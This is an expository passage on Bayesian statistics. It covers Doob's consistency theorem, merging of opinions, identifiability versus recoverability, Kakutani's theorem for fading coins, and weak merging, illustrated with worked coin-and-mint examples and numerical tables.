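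The first step is easy for a coin, because the bias is the long-run share of heads. For a die, we use the long-run share of each face. For observations that can be any number, we can choose a countable list of sets rich enough that the long-run shares of observations in them determine the whole distribution. Because the parameter is identifiable, only one value of it gives this distribution. The infinite sequence therefore determines the parameter, except on sequences where the law of large numbers fails, which have probability 0.

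Miller found that the difficult part is showing that the rule that maps sequences to parameter values is measurable. Otherwise, an observer could not assign probabilities to its output. The proof uses a deep result from set theory.

The second step concerns any event $E$ that the whole sequence decides, such as "the long-run share of heads is below 0.62". Under Ann's beliefs, her probability for $E$ is a martingale, like the likelihood ratio in the previous section. Suppose a trader trades tickets with her that pay \$1 if $E$ happens, always at a price equal to her current probability. The trader buys one when the price is 40 cents or less, sells it when the price reaches 60 cents or more, and repeats. Each completed round earns at least 20 cents, and the trader can lose at most 40 cents on a last ticket whose price never reaches 60 cents. Ann thinks every trade is fair, so she calculates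 the trader's expected profit as zero. She must therefore expect at most two completed rounds, however long the tossing goes on.

The same argument works for any two price levels. So Ann is certain that her probability will stop swinging and approach a limit.

To see that the limit is the truth, choose an event $F$ that finitely many tosses decide and that differs from $E$ with probability less than some small $\varepsilon$. With countable additivity we can always find one. Once those tosses are in, Ann knows whether $F$ happened, and her probability for $E$ is on average within $2\varepsilon$ of the truth. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the limit must be 1 if $E$ happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Henry, in the previous section, could not find such an $F$ for "heads come up infinitely often", which is why his belief never moved.)

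Lévy's upward theorem generalizes this result from events to quantities. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) calls this convergence a cornerstone of Bayesian epistemology.

Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, combine the steps in a short argument. The sequence determines the bias $p$, so it also determines $p^2$. The observer's expected values of $p$ and $p^2$ therefore tend to their true values. The posterior variance is the expected value of $p^2$ minus the square of the expected value of $p$, so it tends to 0, and the posterior concentrates on the true $p$.

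So far, "almost surely" has referred to the observer's joint belief, in which the parameter is drawn from the prior and the coin is then tossed. For each value of the parameter, the observer has some probability of learning it, and these probabilities average to 1 over the prior. None can exceed 1, so they all equal 1 except on a set of values with prior probability 0, which contains the theorem's exceptions.

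*Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) stresses that the result also holds only event by event. Each event has its own set of exceptional sequences, and the result does not supply one set that works for all events. This matters for Ann because she gives probability 0 to each exact bias, so her probability for the statement that names the true bias never approaches 1. Doob's theorem avoids the problem because it is enough to check the intervals with rational endpoints. There are only countably many of these, so their exceptional sets together still have probability 0.

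### The two parts of an observer's belief

So far we have built each observer's joint belief from a prior on the parameter and a law for the tosses given the parameter. We can also split the same joint belief in the opposite order, into a law $P$ for the complete sequence of tosses, which gives the observer's forecasts, and a belief about the parameter given that sequence. We write $\kappa(A \mid x)$ for the probability that the parameter lies in a set $A$ given the complete sequence $x$.

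After $n$ tosses the observer doesn't yet know the rest of the sequence, so the posterior is an average of the second part over the futures that the first part allows:

$$\Pi(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = E_P\big[\,\kappa(A \mid X) \;\big|\; x_1,\dots,x_n\big].$$

By Lévy's theorem, the right-hand side tends to $\kappa(A \mid x)$, almost surely according to $P$. This needs no assumption about identifiability. Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, show that the posterior always has such a limit. They also show that the observer learns the parameter, apart from a set of values with prior probability 0, exactly when the parameter is recoverable, meaning that some rule gives its value from the complete sequence. In that case, the posterior converges to certainty about the true value. Otherwise, it converges to the observer's opinion about the parameter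 given the complete sequence.

Merging depends only on the first part, because the whole-future distance compares only the observers' laws for the tosses.

Suppose a coin comes from one of three mints. Mints 1 and 2 both make coins of bias 0.6, and mint 3 makes coins of bias 0.4. Ann and Bob start with these beliefs:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Mint 1 (bias 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mint 2 (bias 0.6) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
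| Mint 3 (bias 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| *First part:* probability that the long-run share of heads is 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| *Second part:* probability of mint 1, if the share is 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| *Second part:* probability of mint 1, if the share is 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

After 60 heads in 100 tosses, both are almost certain that the bias is 0.6, and their whole-future distance is below 0.001. Ann gives mint 1 a probability of 0.67 and Bob gives it 0.25, and more tosses will not make these probabilities converge.

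The tosses raised Ann's probability for mint 1 from 0.50 to 0.67 because they ruled out mint 3. They could not change how she divides her belief between mints 1 and 2, which was two to one before the first toss and will stay two to one however many tosses she sees. Florens and Simoni state the general result that, given the part of the parameter that the observations can identify, the observer never revises the prior opinion about the rest. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) makes the same point for any dataset of any size.

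The split also shows when merging does bring agreement about the parameter. Suppose the parameter is recoverable, and both observers would recover it from the sequence by the same rule. Then "the parameter lies in $A$" is equivalent to an event about the sequence and, given the tosses so far, to an event about the rest of the sequence. The observers' posteriors therefore differ on any set of parameter values by at most the whole-future distance $d_n$, so if their beliefs about the sequence merge, they also come to agree about the parameter.

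This is stronger than the agreement that follows from learning alone. Liang notes that if two observers both learn the true value, each posterior gets close to a point mass there, so the posteriors get close to each other. But two posteriors can be close in this sense even if they put their probability on slightly different values. Ann and someone who knew the bias from the start both learn it by the definition above, yet they never agree about whether it is exactly 0.65.

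Two people who always agree about the future can still become certain of different parameter values if they use different rules to read the parameter off the sequence. Suppose a machine's bias toward heads is the average of two settings, so the tosses reveal only the average. Ivan is certain that the two settings are equal, and Julia is certain that the second is 0.5. Both spread their belief evenly over averages from 0.25 to 0.75, so they always agree about the future tosses. If the long-run share of heads is 0.6, Ivan becomes certain that the settings are 0.6 and 0.6, and Julia becomes certain that they are 0.7 and 0.5. Each can work out both settings from the sequence only by using an assumption that can't be tested by tossing.

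This adapts an example from Florens and Simoni, who regard it as artificial to make a parameter identifiable by giving probability 0 to the inconvenient values. We can rule out such cases by requiring a single rule, the same for every prior, that returns the true value with probability 1 under every value of the parameter. Any two observers who use the same laws $P_\theta$ would then read the parameter in the same way. Simons (1971) reports in *Identifying Probability Limits* that Breiman, Le Cam and Schwartz found necessary and sufficient conditions for such a rule to exist.

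For two people's beliefs to settle on the same parameter value, they must use the same laws for how the evidence depends on the parameter. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that the standard results on agreement about parameters assume people know these laws. For example, if the parameter is which mint made a coin, two people who agree that the coin favours heads can become certain of different mints because they disagree about which mint makes such coins.

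### Identifiable but not recoverable

A recoverable parameter is always identifiable. If two values gave the tosses the same law, a rule that returned the first value with probability 1 under that law would return the second with probability 0. The converse also holds for independent repetitions of the same experiment, which was the first step in the proof of Doob's theorem, but it can fail for other processes.

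In an example from Choi and Ramamoorthi, an observer wants to learn a number $\beta$ from a series of readings. The $i$-th reading is $\beta x_i$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, where the weights $x_i$ are known. If at least one weight is nonzero, different values of $\beta$ give different laws for the readings, so $\beta$ is identifiable. But it is recoverable only if the squares of the weights sum to infinity.

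To see the effect, suppose the observer's prior for $\beta$ is also a bell curve with standard deviation 1. After $n$ readings, the posterior standard deviation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + x_1^2 + \cdots + x_n^2}}.$$

| Weight of the $i$-th reading | After 100 readings | After 1,000,000 readings | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0 |
| $1/\sqrt{i}$ | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $1/i$ | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

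With weights of $1/i$, the readings remove less than 40% of the observer's initial uncertainty, nearly all of it in the first 100 readings. Each later reading still carries some information about $\beta$, but the total is finite. With weights of $1/\sqrt{i}$, the total is infinite, so the observer eventually learns $\beta$, but getting the standard deviation down to 0.1 would take more than $10^{42}$ readings. Recoverability is a property of the infinite sequence, so it may not help an observer who has only finitely many readings.

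The sharp division follows from a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which QuantEcon applies to normally distributed observations like these. Suppose the observations are independent under each of two laws, and no single observation can rule out either law. Then either the two laws agree completely about which events have probability 0, or some event about the infinite sequence is certain under one and has probability 0 under the other. In the first case, the likelihood ratio converges to a finite positive number, and even the complete sequence rules out neither law. The same can happen with a coin whose bias depends less on the parameter with each toss, as an example in the next section shows.

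Even if the infinite sequence can separate every pair of values, there may be no single rule that picks the right value out of a continuum. Choi and Ramamoorthi describe the step from pairs to a single rule as potentially "formidable". Schwartz avoids this difficulty by assuming directly that the parameter is recoverable. The second step of the proof then works unchanged for observations that depend on each other or whose distributions change.

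That version of the theorem is very general, but the learning it guarantees may not improve the observer's forecasts. *Learning the Ergodic Decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2014) discusses an example in which an observer is certain that a coin is fair, but takes the parameter to be the entire infinite sequence of results. This parameter is recoverable. A neighbourhood of the true value consists of all the sequences that share its first $m$ results, for some $m$, and after $m$ tosses the observer gives it probability 1. So the observer learns the parameter in the sense defined above, but their forecast for the next toss stays at 1/2 forever, while someone who knew the parameter would predict every toss with certainty.

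## Agreeing about every future toss without learning the parameter

An observer can learn a parameter without forecasting any better, as happens when the parameter is the sequence of tosses itself. Conversely, two people can come to give every future event the same probability while permanently keeping very different opinions about what produced the tosses. The mints that made identical coins were an easy case, because no toss carried any evidence about the mint. In the examples below, the tosses do carry evidence about the parameter, but the total amount is limited, even over an infinite sequence.

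### One coin from an unknown mint

Mint X makes coins with biases spread evenly from 0 to 1. Mint Y makes coins with density $2p$ at bias $p$, so coins near 0.8 are twice as common as coins near 0.4. Someone takes one coin from one of the mints and tosses it forever. The parameter is which mint the coin came from. Ann thinks the probability that it came from mint Y is 10%, and Bob thinks it is 80%.

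To find the probability of a record under each mint, average $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ over the biases that the mint produces. The likelihood ratio in favour of mint Y after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 2p \cdot p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp} = \frac{2(k+1)}{n+2}.$$

If the long-run share of heads is 0.6, the ratio tends to $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. This is the ratio of the densities at 0.6, which are 1.2 for mint Y and 1 for mint X. The same rule applied to the two Beta priors at the start. QuantEcon derives the rule for any two priors on a bias.

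Ann starts with odds of 1 to 9 on mint Y. Multiplying by 1.2 gives odds of 0.133, a probability of 11.8%. Bob starts with odds of 4 to 1 and ends with 4.8 to 1, a probability of 82.8%.

| Tosses seen | Ann's probability for mint Y | Bob's probability for mint Y | Gap | Whole-future distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 80.0% | 70.0 points | 0.175 |
| 10, with 6 heads | 11.5% | 82.4% | 70.9 points | 0.068 |
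| 100, with 60 heads | 11.7% | 82.7% | 71.0 points | 0.023 |
| 1,000, with 600 heads | 11.8% | 82.8% | 71.0 points | 0.007 |
| Limit | 11.8% | 82.8% | 71.0 points | 0 |

Ann's prior for the bias has density $0.9 + 0.2p$ and Bob's has density $0.2 + 1.6p$. Both densities are smooth and positive at the true bias, 0.6, so both posteriors for the bias concentrate there and, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, merge. But Ann and Bob end up slightly further apart about the mint than they began. The tosses raise both people's odds by the same factor, which raises Ann's probability by 1.8 percentage points and Bob's by 2.8.

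With these starting beliefs, the gap ends wider than 70 points whenever the coin favours heads, and is widest, at 71.4 points, when the long-run share of heads is 0.75. A coin that favours tails brings them closer, because it is evidence against mint Y and lowers Bob's belief in mint Y more than Ann's. If heads came up 5% of the time, the factor would be 0.1, and Ann would end at 1.1% and Bob at 28.6%.

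### Why the evidence about the mint stops

The tosses give information about the mint only through the coin's bias. *Hierarchical Models*, an online chapter that works through a textbook by Kruschke, explains that for a single coin from a single mint, once the bias has a fixed value, the tosses are independent of everything above it in the model. Even an endless run of tosses would therefore tell Ann and Bob only the bias, which is a single draw from the mint. Learning that the bias was 0.6 would multiply their odds on mint Y by only 1.2.

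Suppose a third person starts with even odds on the two mints and must guess which one the coin came from after seeing the whole infinite sequence. The best rule is to guess mint Y if heads come up more than half the time, and mint X otherwise. Half of mint X's coins favour tails and three quarters of mint Y's coins favour heads, so the rule is right 62.5% of the time.

More coins from the same mint would settle the question. If we measure evidence in nats, using the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, independent pieces of evidence add up. Five nats is a likelihood ratio of about 148, enough to move someone from even odds to 99.3%. If the mint is Y, each coin, once tossed long enough to reveal its bias, gives an average of $\ln 2 - \frac12$, or 0.19 nats, so five nats takes about 26 coins. If the mint is X, the average is 0.31 nats, so five nats takes about 16 coins.

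The limit also depends on how different the mints are. In *Model Comparison and Hierarchical Modeling*, another chapter based on Kruschke's textbook, a coin comes from one of two mints. One mint's biases follow a Beta(3.5, 8.5) distribution, which peaks at 0.25, and the other's follow a Beta(8.5, 3.5) distribution, which peaks at 0.75. After 6 heads in 9 tosses, the likelihood ratio is 4.7 in favour of the heads-favouring mint, and a person who began with even odds gives it 82%. If that person kept tossing and the proportion of heads settled at two thirds, the evidence would be strong but finite, because the ratio of the densities there is $(p/(1-p))^5 = 2^5 = 32$, and the person would end at 97%.

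The same thing happens in ordinary statistical work. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* describes an HIV survey of 787 people, with 699 negative results, 52 positive results and 36 missing ones. To estimate how common HIV is, analysts often assume that whether a result is missing is unrelated to whether the person is infected. They can't test this assumption with the data, since nobody knows the missing results. A statistician who starts by giving the assumption even odds will still end up giving it a probability of 79%, which raises the odds by a factor of 3.73.

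The evidence comes from the share of results that are missing. In the model with the assumption, the prior spreads this share $x$ evenly from 0 to 1. In the model without it, the prior has density $6x(1-x)$, highest at one half. Only 4.6% of the results were missing, which fits the first prior better. The two models therefore correspond to mints X and Y, with $x$ in place of the bias. With unlimited people and the same share missing, the factor would rise only to 3.82, so the 787 people already supplied nearly all the available evidence. If the statistician had used the same prior for $x$ in both models, the factor would have been exactly 1. The 79% is real Bayesian learning, but it depends entirely on a choice of priors that few people would defend as an opinion about infected patients. Florens and Simoni likewise show that data can change beliefs about a parameter they don't identify, if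 the observer averages over the identified parameter using a prior that depends on the unidentified one.

In general, the limiting belief is a bell curve for the part of the parameter that the data reveal (here the bias), multiplied by the observer's unchanged opinion about the rest given that part. According to *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), Poirier described this form in 1998, and Moon and Schorfheide proved in 2012 that the posterior approaches it in total variation.

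### How merging and lasting disagreement fit together

Ann and Bob agree about what each mint would produce, and disagree only about which mint it was. After $n$ tosses, let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be their probabilities for mint Y, and let $D_n$ be the whole-future distance between someone certain of mint X and someone certain of mint Y, after both have seen the same tosses. Ann's forecast of the future is a mixture of these two people's forecasts with weight $a_n$ on mint Y, and Bob's is the same mixture with weight $b_n$. Subtracting one from the other gives

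$$d_n = |a_n - b_n| \times D_n.$$

The formula holds for any parameter with two values, as long as the observers agree on what each value implies for the tosses. The product can go to 0 in two ways. With the coin whose bias was either $q$ or $1-q$, $D_n$ was always 1 because the two biases give different long-run frequencies, so the whole-future distance could shrink only if the observers came to agree about the parameter. With the mints, $|a_n - b_n|$ stays near 0.71 and $D_n$ goes to 0. $D_n$ starts at 0.25 and is 0.032 after 60 heads in 100 tosses, because by then someone certain of mint X and someone certain of mint Y both expect the coin to land heads about 60% of the time.

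So merging guarantees only that the product goes to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues' results on signals of uncertain meaning also rely on the difference between agreeing about future frequencies and agreeing about the state behind them.

### A coin that becomes fair

The mint's effect on the tosses never fades, because the coin keeps the same bias forever. In other models, the evidence about a parameter can also run out because the parameter affects the observations less and less.

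Coin F is always fair. Coin G lands heads on toss $m$ with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{4m},$$

which is 3/4 on the first toss, 5/8 on the second and 0.5025 on the hundredth. All the tosses are independent. The parameter is which coin it is, and the two coins give the tosses different laws, so the parameter is identifiable.

To decide whether an infinite sequence reveals the coin, we need the theorem of Kakutani (1948) from the previous section, together with its test for which of the two cases holds. For each toss, compare the two laws by their affinity. If one law gives heads probability $p_m$ and the other gives it $q_m$, the affinity is

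$$\rho_m = \sqrt{p_m q_m} + \sqrt{(1-p_m)(1-q_m)}.$$

The affinity of the two laws on a toss is 1 if they agree about that toss and smaller the more they differ. If the product of the affinities over all the tosses is positive, each law is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. If the product is 0, someone who sees the complete sequence can tell the laws apart with certainty.

The proof, which QuantEcon sketches, uses the square root of the likelihood ratio. Let $Z_n$ be the ratio of G's probability for the first $n$ tosses to F's. Heads on toss $m$ multiplies it by $1 + \frac{1}{2m}$, and tails multiplies it by $1 - \frac{1}{2m}$. If the coin is F, this factor averages 1, but its square root averages less than 1. The average of the square root is the toss's affinity, which for the first toss is $\frac12\sqrt{1.5} + \frac12\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.966$. Since the tosses are independent,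 the average of $\sqrt{Z_n}$ is the product of the first $n$ affinities.

If that product goes to 0, then $Z_n$ goes to 0 almost surely under F, so the complete sequence rules out G. If the product has a positive limit, the average squared change in $\sqrt{Z}$ between toss $N$ and a later toss $M$ is $2(1 - \rho_{N+1}\cdots\rho_M)$, which is close to 0 once $N$ is large. The ratio then converges to a limit whose average under F is 1, and weighting F's probabilities by that limit gives G's.

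For coins F and G, the affinities are 0.966, 0.992, 0.996 and so on. The shortfall $1 - \rho_m$ is about $1/(32m^2)$, so the shortfalls have a finite sum. The product of the affinities is therefore positive, about 0.946, and the two laws are mutually absolutely continuous.

*A Phase Transition in Random Coin Tossing*, by Levin, Pemantle and Peres, gives a shortcut for comparing a coin with a fair one. It states Kakutani's result in terms of the coin's bias on each toss, which is the average score when heads counts as $+1$ and tails as $-1$. If the squared biases have a finite sum, the coin's law and the fair coin's law are mutually absolutely continuous. Otherwise, one can tell with certainty from the infinite sequence of tosses which coin produced it. Coin G's bias on toss $m$ is $1/(2m)$, so its squared biases sum to $\pi^2/24$, or about 0.41.

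Mutual absolute continuity means that whatever is almost sure for a fair coin is almost sure for coin G, so mathematicians can avoid proving some results twice. *A Goldbach-Type Problem for Random Multiplicative Functions* (2026) attaches a random sign to each prime number. It proves error bounds for fair signs, then extends them to nearly fair signs, whose departures from fairness have a finite sum of squares.

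### How well endless tosses identify the coin

Suppose a person with even odds on F and G sees the whole infinite sequence and says "G" if it falls in some set $E$. The chance of being right is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(P_G(E) - P_F(E)\big),$$

so the best possible chance is one half plus half the whole-future distance between the two laws. If $\rho$ is the product of the affinities, that distance is at most $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With $\rho = 0.946$, the bound is 0.32, and the chance of naming the coin correctly is at most about 66%.

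The bound is slightly loose. The distance, calculated numerically, is about 0.27, so the best chance of being right is about 64%. Someone who looks only at the first toss, and says "G" if it lands heads, is right 62.5% of the time, so all the other tosses together add about one percentage point.

The average evidence is equally small. If the coin is G, the infinite sequence gives an average of 0.21 nats in favour of G, a factor of 1.24, and 0.13 of those nats come from the first toss. If the coin is F, the average is 0.23 nats in favour of F (exactly $\frac12\ln\frac{\pi}{2}$, from Wallis's product for $\pi$). Suppose Ann initially gives G 10%, Bob gives it 80%, and the evidence multiplies the odds on G by exactly 1.24. Ann ends at 12.1% and Bob at 83.2%, both close to where they started.

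They merge anyway, and so would two people who were each certain of a different coin. Someone sure of F and someone sure of G begin with a whole-future distance of 0.27. This falls to about 0.06 after 10 tosses, 0.02 after 100 and 0.002 after 10,000, however the tosses land, because they are independent. Neither person ever changes their mind about the coin. By contrast, the distance between the pair who were certain of biases 0.30 and 0.75 stayed at 1. Certainty about rival hypotheses prevents merging only if some event in the complete sequence has probability 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other.

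A score shows why the tosses can't separate the coins. It adds $1/m$ for heads on toss $m$ and subtracts $1/m$ for tails, which weights each toss in proportion to the evidence it gives about the coin. Over the infinite sequence, the total converges to a random number. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.28 if the coin is F, while its mean is 0.82 and its standard deviation is slightly smaller if the coin is G. These two distributions overlap heavily, and more tosses can't separate them because the limit already includes every toss.

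### What remains unknown in each case

The previous section split an observer's belief into a law for the complete sequence and an opinion about the parameter given that sequence. Merging concerns the law for the sequence. The lasting disagreement in both examples is in the opinion about the parameter, but it gets there differently. For an observer whose prior probability is $\pi$, the final odds are

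$$\text{mint Y: } \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times 2\bar p, \qquad\qquad \text{coin G: } \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times \prod_{m=1}^{\infty}\Big(1 + \frac{s_m}{2m}\Big),$$

where $\bar p$ is the long-run share of heads, and $s_m$ is $+1$ if toss $m$ lands heads and $-1$ if it lands tails.

The odds on mint Y depend on the sequence only through $\bar p$. More tosses reveal the bias more exactly, but they give no information about the mint beyond what the bias gives. An observer who missed the first billion tosses but saw all the rest would reach the same odds, because the remaining tosses have the same long-run share of heads.

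For coin G, the long-run share is 1/2 whichever coin it is, so it doesn't help identify the coin. Each toss is direct evidence about which coin it is, but the factors approach 1, and most of the evidence is in the first few tosses. An observer who missed the first 100 tosses would have at most a 51% chance of naming the coin correctly after seeing all the rest, compared with 64% for someone who saw every toss.

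An observer could learn more about the mint by tossing more of its coins. To learn more about the fading coin, the observer would need to have been present earlier, or to start again with a new coin of the same kind.

### A slower fade

Now suppose that the bias fades as $1/(4\sqrt m)$ instead of $1/(4m)$. This coin, H, also lands heads with probability 3/4 on the first toss. On toss 100 its probability of heads is 0.525, and it keeps falling toward 1/2.

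On Levin and colleagues' scale the bias at toss $m$ is $1/(2\sqrt m)$, so its square is $1/(4m)$. The sum of these squares is infinite, so the product of the affinities is 0 and the infinite sequence determines which coin was tossed. One rule for identifying the coin adds $1/\sqrt m$ if toss $m$ is a head and subtracts it if toss $m$ is a tail, then divides the total after $n$ tosses by $\ln n$. The result almost surely tends to 0 if the coin is fair and to 1/2 if it is H. Anyone who starts with positive probability on each coin therefore ends up certain of the right one.

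But the sum grows very slowly. The table gives the average evidence against the fair coin, in nats, when the tosses come from the fading coin.

| Tosses | Coin G, fading as $1/(4m)$ | Coin H, fading as $1/(4\sqrt m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 1.81 |
| $10^{17}$ | 0.21 | 4.97 |

For coin H, the evidence grows like $\frac18 \ln n$, so each tenfold increase in the number of tosses adds only 0.29 nats. Reaching five nats takes about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ tosses, or almost four billion years at one toss per second. Even then, the evidence has a standard deviation of about 3 nats, so there is roughly a 6% chance that the record favours the fair coin when the tosses came from H.

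In a million tosses, coin H produces on average 500 more heads than a fair coin would, and the standard deviation of the count is also 500. Both grow like $\frac12\sqrt n$, so the average surplus stays at one standard deviation however long the record, and the total count never gives more than weak evidence. An observer can tell the two coins apart only by combining the evidence from separate stretches of the record, each many times longer than the one before. For coin G, the average surplus in a million tosses is 3.6 heads.

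So for any observer with a finite life, the difference between G and H is much smaller than you would expect from the theorem. After a million tosses, someone who started at even odds and saw average evidence for H would give H a probability of 86%. That is higher than the 55% that average evidence would give G, but most people wouldn't call it having learned the coin.

### Biased tosses at hidden times

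With both fading coins, the observer knows how biased toss $m$ would be. Levin and colleagues study a case in which the schedule of biased tosses is random and hidden. A walker moves at random, tossing a biased coin whenever they are back at the starting point and a fair coin everywhere else. An observer sees the tosses but not the walk, and wants to know the bias.

If the walker moves one step left or right along a line, the chance of being at the start after $n$ steps falls like $1/\sqrt n$, and the walker returns about 800 times on average in the first million steps. Harris and Keane showed that in this case the bias, whatever it is, can be determined from the complete record.

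If the walker moves on a two-dimensional grid, the chance of a return at step $n$ falls like $1/n$, and the average number of returns in a million steps is about four. Levin and colleagues proved that no record can then rule out any bias. This holds even for a coin that always lands heads, because the observer can't tell which heads came from the walker's returns, although there are infinitely many of them. Two people who are certain of different biases would merge on every future toss but never change their opinions about the bias, as with coins F and G.

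When the chance of being at the start falls like $n^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 1, its squares have a finite sum. Harris and Keane conjectured that the record could then never distinguish the biased coin from a fair one, and proved this for small biases. Levin and colleagues found walks for which the conjecture fails when the bias is large, because the walker tends to linger at the start and toss the biased coin many times in a row. The longest run of heads in $n$ tosses of a fair coin is about $\log_2 n$, and these walks keep producing longer ones. Each such walk has a critical bias, which independent tosses never have. Below it, the record never provides enough evidence to identify the coin, and two observers' predictions can merge while they disagree forever about whether the coin was ever biased. Above it, the long runs reveal the bias.

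## Agreeing about the next toss but not about the whole future

In the last section's examples, two people came to agree about every future event while still disagreeing about a parameter. Two people can also agree about each next toss while their disagreement about the whole future stays large or even grows.

Ann's new prior is spread evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. Bob's new prior gives a 50% chance that the coin is exactly fair and spreads the other 50% as Ann's does. They see 50 heads in 100 tosses.

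Ann's forecast after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, so she forecasts heads with probability 51/102, or 0.5. Bob's forecast averages the fair coin's 0.5 with Ann's 0.5, so it is 0.5 too. But a fair coin gives this record a higher probability than Ann does, because she also allowed for many biases that would rarely produce 50 heads. The likelihood ratio in favour of "exactly fair" is

$$(n+1)\binom{n}{k}2^{-n} = 101 \times 0.0796 \approx 8.04.$$

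Bob began at even odds, so he is now 89% sure that the coin is exactly fair. The other 11% of his belief is identical to Ann's. His gap with Ann on any event is therefore 0.89 times the gap between Ann and someone certain that the coin is fair. That person gives probability 1 to the event "the long-run frequency of heads is exactly one half", while Ann gives it 0, as she does every exact value. So the whole-future distance between Ann and Bob is 0.89, up from 0.5 before the first toss.

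After 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the likelihood ratio is about 80, Bob is 98.8% sure that the coin is exactly fair, and the distance is about 0.99. Yet Ann is 95% sure that the bias lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and her forecast for the next toss is the same as Bob's.

If the coin is not fair, the distance goes to 0 instead, though it may take a while to start falling. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, Bob still gives "exactly fair" a probability of 52%, slightly more than he began with. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, he gives it less than one in ten million.

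Ann's and Bob's forecasts for the next toss converge for every coin. The gap between them is Bob's probability that the coin is exactly fair, multiplied by the distance of Ann's forecast from 0.5. Ann's forecast tends to 0.5 if the coin is fair, and Bob's probability that it is fair tends to 0 if it isn't.

### Weak and almost weak merging

Economists gave this kind of agreement a name. Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1994, extended Blackwell and Dubins's work because they were studying infinitely repeated games and economies that change over time. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, gives the definition of weak merging in a convenient form. An observer's belief $P$ weakly merges with a law $Q$ if, for every fixed number $k$,

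$$\sup_{E}\left|P(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\right| \to 0 \quad\text{almost surely according to } Q,$$

where $E$ ranges over the events that the next $k$ tosses decide. Strong merging, the kind that Blackwell and Dubins proved, lets $E$ range over all events about the rest of the sequence.

Checking $k=1$ is enough. The gap on events about the next two tosses is at most the gap on the next toss plus the expected value under $Q$ of the next-toss gap one toss later. If the next-toss gap goes to 0 almost surely, so does its expected value one toss ahead, and the same argument extends to any fixed number of tosses.

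In *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), Lehrer and Smorodinsky introduced a still weaker notion called almost weak merging. It requires forecasts for the near future to converge except at occasional times, which make up a vanishing share of all tosses. Suppose a coin is fair, but Bob is certain that tosses 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on land heads with probability 0.9 and that all the others are fair. His beliefs don't weakly merge with the truth, because he will be badly wrong infinitely often. They do almost weakly merge with it, because the tosses he is wrong about become increasingly rare, with only 7 in the first million.

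Almost weak merging depends on how fast evidence builds up against the observer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines a belief as weakly dominating the true law if the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, divided by the number of tosses, almost surely tends to 0. The evidence may grow without limit, but it must grow more slowly than the number of tosses. In the example of the powers of ten, each exceptional toss gives an average of 0.51 nats of evidence against Bob, which adds up to 3.6 nats over a million tosses. For someone certain of the wrong fixed bias, every toss adds the same average amount, so the condition fails.

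### How far ahead they agree

Weak merging fixes the number of future tosses first and then lets the evidence accumulate, so at any moment the observers may still disagree a great deal about a longer run of tosses. The table gives the largest difference between Ann's and Bob's probabilities for any event decided by a given number of future tosses.

| Events decided by | After 50 heads in 100 | After 5,000 heads in 10,000 |
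|---|---|---|
| the next toss | 0 | 0 |
| the next 100 tosses | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| the next 10,000 tosses | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| the next 1,000,000 tosses | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| the whole future | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The gap grows down each column. Along each row except the last, it shrinks with more evidence or was already zero. The figure of 0.71 after 100 tosses comes from the event that the next 10,000 tosses will include between 4,893 and 5,107 heads. Bob gives this event a probability of 88% and Ann gives it 17%. She thinks the bias could easily be 0.47 or 0.53, which would produce about 300 heads fewer or more than 5,000.

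If Ann and Bob look ahead by as many tosses as they have already seen, their disagreement doesn't fade. It is 0.14 after 100 tosses and 0.16 after 10,000, and it tends to about 0.17 as long as the record stays evenly split. This example shows why horizons between the next toss and the whole future can behave differently from either. Huttegger and colleagues also study such horizons.

### Learning the bias without merging with the truth

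Ann's probability for the event on which she and Bob disagree also differs from the true probability. As the first section showed for a coin of bias 0.65, an observer with a smooth prior learns the bias and comes to forecast the next toss correctly, but never agrees about the whole future with someone who knows the bias.

This happens because some probabilities change smoothly with the bias and others jump. A coin with bias $p$ lands heads three times in a row with probability $p^3$. Ann's probability for three heads is the average of $p^3$ over her beliefs about $p$, so if those beliefs are concentrated near 0.5, it is close to $0.5^3$. The same holds for any event about a fixed number of tosses. But the probability that the long-run frequency is exactly one half is 1 if $p=0.5$ and 0 for every other value, however close. Ann's probability for this event is therefore 0 unless she gives positive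 probability to $p=0.5$ exactly.

So two observers with smooth priors can merge with each other about the whole future while neither merges with the law that generates the tosses. Both have learned the bias, with the same small remaining uncertainty about it.

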